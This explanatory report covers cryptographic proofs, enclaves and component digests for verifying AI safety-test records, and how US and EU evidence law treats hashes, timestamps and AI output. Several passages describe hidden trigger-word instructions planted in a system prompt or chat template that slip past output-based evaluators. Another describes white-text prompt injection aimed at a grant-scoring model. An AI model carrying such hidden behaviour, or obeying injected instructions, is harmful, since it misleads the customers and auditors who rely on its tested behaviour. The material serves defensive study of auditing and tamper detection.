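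1. The developer adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, 5 + 7x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 5 and 12, which add up to 17, as claimed. The reader picks a random x, say 4, where it gives 33.
2. The developer puts x = 4 into the formula and sends 11 + 11y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 11 and 22, which add up to 33. The reader picks a random y, say 6, where it gives 77.
3. The developer opens the commitment at this one point, and the reader checks that g(4, 6) is indeed 77.

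Now suppose the developer claims a total of 18. It has to send a false line in the first step, say 6 + 6x, which gives 6 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 1. At x = 4 this line gives 30, so the second line has to be false too, say 11 + 8y, which gives 11 at y = 0 and 19 at y = 1. At y = 6 the second line gives 59, but the commitment gives 77, so the reader catches the lie. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the developer escapes detection only if the reader happens to pick that point in one of the steps.

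A sumcheck needs one more step each time the quantity of numbers doubles, so a million numbers need 20 steps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumchecks to cover a language model's whole computation, with random values drawn from a set of about 2^124. The software derives these values from hashes of the developer's earlier messages, so the developer and reader don't have to exchange messages.

### How large a model proofs can handle

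In 2024, the largest language models with such proofs had 13 billion parameters (weights), and a proof could take almost 15 minutes. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) still described proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters, but that changed within seven months.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. It handles about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor, and the proofs do not reveal the model's weights. Solberg's system, Sable, handles models with about 32 billion parameters. For one of them, proving a text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds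 and cost 6.4 cents.

Proofs still take far longer to produce than answers. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Song puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. If Heron-2 were a model of Sable's size and each of the 500 questions and answers filled 4,096 tokens, the proofs would take 13 hours, cost $32 and fill about 70 gigabytes. An important safety test could easily justify that, but a provider could hardly do this for every customer.

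By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of a reply, and a truncated reply passes as complete. In a refusal test, an evaluator could cut off a harmful answer after its polite opening so that it looks like a refusal. Sable covers every token and the point where the reply ends, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

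Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can change with the server's load. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. A proved score therefore applies to the whole-number version, and customers benefit fully only if the provider serves them that version.

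Song's own system avoids this problem by checking random samples of the computation that the server performed. With its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also samples the computation, checking only the values along a path through the network. A reader can check its proofs in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof discloses some of the weights.

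### Choosing a method

| Evidence | Who could still deceive the reader about the run | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned declaration | Anyone who can edit the record | Almost none |
| Evaluator's signature | The evaluator, or a thief with its key | Under a millisecond |
| Provider's receipts | The provider, or a thief with its key | Milliseconds per answer |
| Enclave | The hardware's maker, someone who breaks the hardware, or the author of code that nobody has read | Less than 5% by Nvidia's figure, 2.2 times in the prototype without a graphics processor |
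| Proof of each answer | Someone who gives the committed model a false name, or misgrades the answers | About 40 to 90 times the computing |

An evaluator can combine these methods. When a test runs through a provider's service, signing the record and keeping the receipts would take almost no effort, and a forger would then need help from both the evaluator and the provider. An enclave is worth the extra effort when the developer has a reason to cheat or when the questions must stay secret. If the model is open-weight, other labs can rerun the test with much less computation than a proof requires, although a rerun doesn't show who ran the original.

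### The model tested and the model deployed

Even perfect evidence about a test in March doesn't show that customers get the same system in April. Besides the model, a deployed system has standing instructions (the system prompt), tools, documents to search and software that edits the answers. A provider can change any of these without changing the system's name.

Testing the deployed system again may not reveal the change. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, altered one component at a time in six ways, such as substituting a smaller model or adding an unauthorised instruction to the system prompt. They collected 7,560 answers from altered and unaltered systems, and three kinds of evaluator graded them without seeing anything else:

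| Evaluator | Accepted from unaltered systems | Accepted from altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, a commercial model | 99.7% | 94.1% |

The evaluators judged whether the answers were good, and most of the altered systems' answers were. GPT-5-nano was also more lenient than the rules with unaltered systems, so its higher figure doesn't mean that better judges are always worse at this task. Asking GPT-5-nano directly about tampering didn't help, since it flagged 54.0% of the answers from unaltered systems and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt.

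The most dangerous change was a hidden instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared in the user's message. On the ordinary test, which never used the word, the altered system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 prompts that contained the word, 81% of the answers were harmful, and with a more capable model all of them were.

Su and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test of outputs can tell an altered system from the original. The limit depends on ε, which measures how much the two systems' answers differ on average over the kind of question in the test. For systems that always answer the same way, ε is the share of questions on which they disagree. After N questions, the chance of flagging the altered system can exceed the chance of wrongly flagging the original by at most N × ε. If the systems disagree on one question in 10,000, that difference is at most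 5 percentage points after 500 questions. If they never disagree on such questions, ε is zero and no number of questions can distinguish them.

Comparing digests avoids this limit. The researchers hashed six components of the tested system and compared the digests with those of the running system. The comparison exposed all six kinds of alteration in the main study and showed which component had changed. It also exposed the hidden instruction in a separate experiment.

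The comparison covers only the components on the list. When the researchers put the hidden instruction into the chat template, which was not on the list and which turns a conversation into text for the model, all six digests matched even though 86.2% of the answers to prompts with the trigger word were harmful. A harmless change can also cause a mismatch. For example, a reworded system prompt has a new digest even if the system behaves the same. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of harm, but it is a reason to ask the provider what changed.

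The study also assumes that the running system's digests are genuine. A dishonest provider could send customers the digests of the tested system and run a different one. Su and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to include each component's digest and how the evaluator obtained it, whether from the provider's declaration, a signed build record, or a chip's attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues include the last option in their design. Customers use the model through an enclave that first gets the audit's signed statement from the public log and stops if the model's digest doesn't match the one in the statement. With every reply, the chip signs the model's digest together with the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A Heron-2 customer could then check that the reply came from the model that scored 471. The enclave would have to do the same for the system prompt and the tools, which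 are not part of the model's weights.

### What no attestation covers

Bicakci designed an enclave for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The chip signs the digests of the application, the model and the scoring rules, together with the score. Bicakci states that this "does not certify that the model made a good decision". For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page. The design includes a filter for such instructions, but if it misses one and the model follows it, the signatures will still be valid.

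Attestation also can't show whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If Heron-2's 500 questions all ask for dangerous help bluntly in English, 471 refusals are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a request in another language or one disguised as chemistry homework. If the harness cuts off each answer after 50 words, an enclave will still run it as written, and the chip will sign the misleading total.

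To find such faults, someone has to read the questions, the grading rule and a good sample of the answers. Outsiders can't do that when the questions are secret. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions beforehand, so the regulator could publish its own assessment of the test next to the signed result.

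## What courts and regulators take a hash to prove

American evidence rules and European Union law both give hashes or timestamps a definite but narrow legal effect. They help a party show that a file is unchanged, but not that its contents are true.

### A certified copy in an American court

Anyone who offers a document in a US federal court first has to authenticate it by giving enough evidence to find that it is what they claim. Authenticating electronic files used to require a witness, often at great expense. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, the judge would admit an archived web page only if the prosecution brought the archive's records custodian from San Francisco to Maryland to testify, according to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016).

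Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a party to authenticate copied electronic data with a written certificate instead of live testimony. In it, a qualified person certifies that they compared the copy with the original, normally by hash, and that the two matched. The party must also give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), from the committee that drafted the rule, states that matching hashes make it "highly improbable" that the files are not identical.

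This comparison is weaker than a check against a published seal, because the technician compares the copy with the original only as it stands on the day of copying. If someone changed four of Heron-2's scores in April and a technician copied the file in October, the hashes would match and the certificate would be accurate. To rule out an April edit, the party also needs a hash of the file from March and evidence of its date.

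### Objections that remain after a match

The committee wrote that a certificate can establish only authenticity. The other side can still object that the material is hearsay or irrelevant, or, in a criminal case, that the defendant has a right to confront the witness behind it. If prosecutors offer a copied hard drive, for example, the defendant can accept that the copy is exact and argue that somebody else put the files there. A companion rule, 902(13), covers computer-generated records. Authenticating a spreadsheet under that rule "establishes only that the output came from the computer", so the other side can still argue that the numbers are unreliable.

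Hearsay is a statement a person made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Courts distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* treats pure machine output as not being hearsay, since a machine is not a person, but one file can contain both machine output and hearsay. A phone's log of which numbers exchanged messages, and when, is machine output, but a message in that log reading "Last week Tammy told me she saw Dan shoot him" is still hearsay if prosecutors use it against Dan.

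The Heron-2 record also mixes machine output with people's statements. The harness recorded the start and end times. Heron-2's answers are probably not hearsay either, because a party would offer them to show what the model wrote, not to prove that its instructions work. But the words "independent evaluator" are a person's statement, and so is any score a human grader entered.

To use those parts as proof, a party could rely on the exception for records that a business keeps routinely. In *United States v. Browne*, an appeals court refused to apply this exception to the content of Facebook chats, because Facebook neither checked nor relied on what its users wrote. An evaluator has a better argument because it does rely on its graders' scores, but it would have to make that argument separately from the hash certificate, which doesn't support it.

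### When a language model did the grading

Many evaluators use a language model as the grader, so their records contain AI output. Under Rule 702 in American law, a party whose expert witness relies on AI output must show that the expert's methods are reliable. It is unclear whether any such requirement applies when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button", in the words of Judge Furman, the committee's chair (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

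Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to such output, but it is not law and may never be. The committee published a first version in August 2025 that covered all "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters thought that term was too broad. Some thought there was not yet a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts already faced one, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and decided not to advance it. The committee above it took the same view in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

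Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the rule is at least three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

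The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent bodies have evaluated the system. The note includes no requirement for hashes or any other protection against editing. It states that authenticating the output under Rule 902(13) is not enough.

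Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts could then use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Under Bellin's proposal, a grading model's verdict that answer 88 was harmful would be hearsay if a party offered it to prove that the answer was harmful. Heron-2's own answers would mostly still fall outside the rule.

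The current rules separate authenticity from reliability less cleanly than these proposals suggest. Rule 901(b)(9), a long-standing way to authenticate machine output, requires a process that "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(13) uses the same words. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording conflates the two questions, and a warning that removing Rule 901(b)(9) could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records. Furman's committee distinguishes the two questions by the strength of proof required. A party normally needs only enough evidence to support a finding of authenticity, but to establish reliability it must show that the method is more likely than not sound.

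A second draft, Rule 901(c), would raise the standard for authenticity when a party suspects a deepfake. The accuser would first need evidence that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to prove it more likely than not authentic, even if it had a hash certificate. The draft covers text, so it could apply to 500 refusals that a language model invented. The committee is holding it in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

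### Timestamps in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, gives some timestamps more weight than American rules do. A court may not reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. This protection covers an OpenTimestamps proof, but the party using the proof still has to persuade the court that it is sound.

Article 41 requires courts to presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data bound to them is intact (current text in Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, 2024). A party that disputes either point has to produce evidence to the contrary.

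A provider of qualified timestamps must use an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and pass an outside audit before it issues its first one and again every two years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) added detailed standards. A provider that follows them keeps its signing key in a certified device, uses hash functions that meet EU cryptographic guidance, and commissions a penetration test every year. It also supports RFC 3161, the usual protocol for timestamping authorities, so an evaluator can probably keep its existing software and send requests to a qualified provider.

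*Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic time stamps* (2016), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that such a timestamp does not prove where the data came from or commit anyone to the content. For proof of origin, ENISA recommends adding a qualified electronic signature or, for an organisation, a qualified electronic seal.

The presumption also does not cover edits made before the stamp. If the evaluator submitted only the manifest's digest, it still has to show that the files in court produce that digest.

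Since May 2024, eIDAS has also covered electronic ledgers, which could suit a registry of evaluation runs. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) requires a qualified ledger to establish the origin of its entries, keep them in a unique order and make any later change immediately detectable. The legal presumption in Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024) covers only the entries' order and integrity. A party therefore doesn't have to overcome a presumption to dispute an entry's origin or to argue that the evaluator never entered some of its runs.

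### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires logs but does not require anyone to seal them. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks. A system that uses Heron-2 to sort emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law sets a different period. Neither article requires a hash, a signature or any other protection against editing.

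Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter them, which may lead a provider to protect its logs from intruders, but it doesn't stop the provider from editing those logs itself. A provider that gave a regulator falsified logs could be fined for supplying incorrect information, but the regulator would first have to discover the edit.

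These are logs of a system in use, and the Act treats test records separately. The provider's technical documentation must include test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. A reader can see from the signatures who is responsible, but the Act doesn't require an independent timestamp, so a provider could sign a report in June and date it March.

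The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and patient triage, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company planning around the later dates should check them against the Act's current text.

### The Heron-2 record in a lawsuit

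Suppose a hospital bought Heron-2 after the developer assured it that the model had passed the 95% test. The model gives a patient dangerous instructions, and the hospital sues the developer in a US federal court. As evidence, the hospital offers the evaluator's record, which shows that the model failed, with 471 refusals out of 500. The test ended at 16:00 on 14 March, and a timestamping authority stamped the manifest's digest at 16:05. In October a technician copied the files from the evaluator's server and certified that the hashes matched.

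The developer can no longer credibly make these objections:

- The hospital's copy differs from the file on the evaluator's server.
- Someone changed the record after 16:05 on 14 March.
- The evaluator wrote the record after learning that a patient had come to harm.

The developer could still challenge the technician's work or show that someone had stolen the authority's key, but it would need evidence. The hospital would also have to authenticate the timestamp, perhaps with a certificate under Rule 902(13), because the federal rules have no presumption like the one in eIDAS. In an EU court, a qualified timestamp would put the burden of proof on the developer.

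Most of the dispute would be about other things:

| What the developer can still argue | What would help the hospital answer |
|---|---|
| The typed statements and human scores are hearsay. | Testimony from the people who entered them, or proof that they are routine business records |
| The grader misread four sarcastic refusals, so the true total is 475, a pass. | An expert who grades the answers again |
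| The harness altered or cut off answers before sealing them. | An outside ledger, or the provider's receipts |
| The evaluator tested a different model under Heron-2's name. | The provider's receipts, or a signed statement from an enclave |
| The evaluator ran ten tests and kept the worst. | A plan registered in advance, with a list of every run |
| The developer ran the test again and got 476. | Several repeat runs that show how much the total varies |
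| The test says little about the system the hospital used, which had other instructions and tools. | Digests of both systems' components, and an expert on the test |

A judge would probably admit the record despite most of these arguments and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. The hearsay objection is the most likely to get part of the record excluded.

Parties seldom raise the authenticity objections that a seal answers. The committee proposed Rule 902(14) because it had found that electronic evidence is "rarely the subject of a legitimate authenticity dispute". In an ordinary lawsuit, the certificate would therefore mainly save the cost of a witness. Authenticity disputes may be more common over evaluation records, since the people who hold them often have a reason to edit them.

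The developer's best argument is probably about grading, because four grading mistakes are enough to reverse the result. The seal helps both sides here, because their experts can read the same 29 failed answers and know that neither side rewrote them after the patient was hurt.
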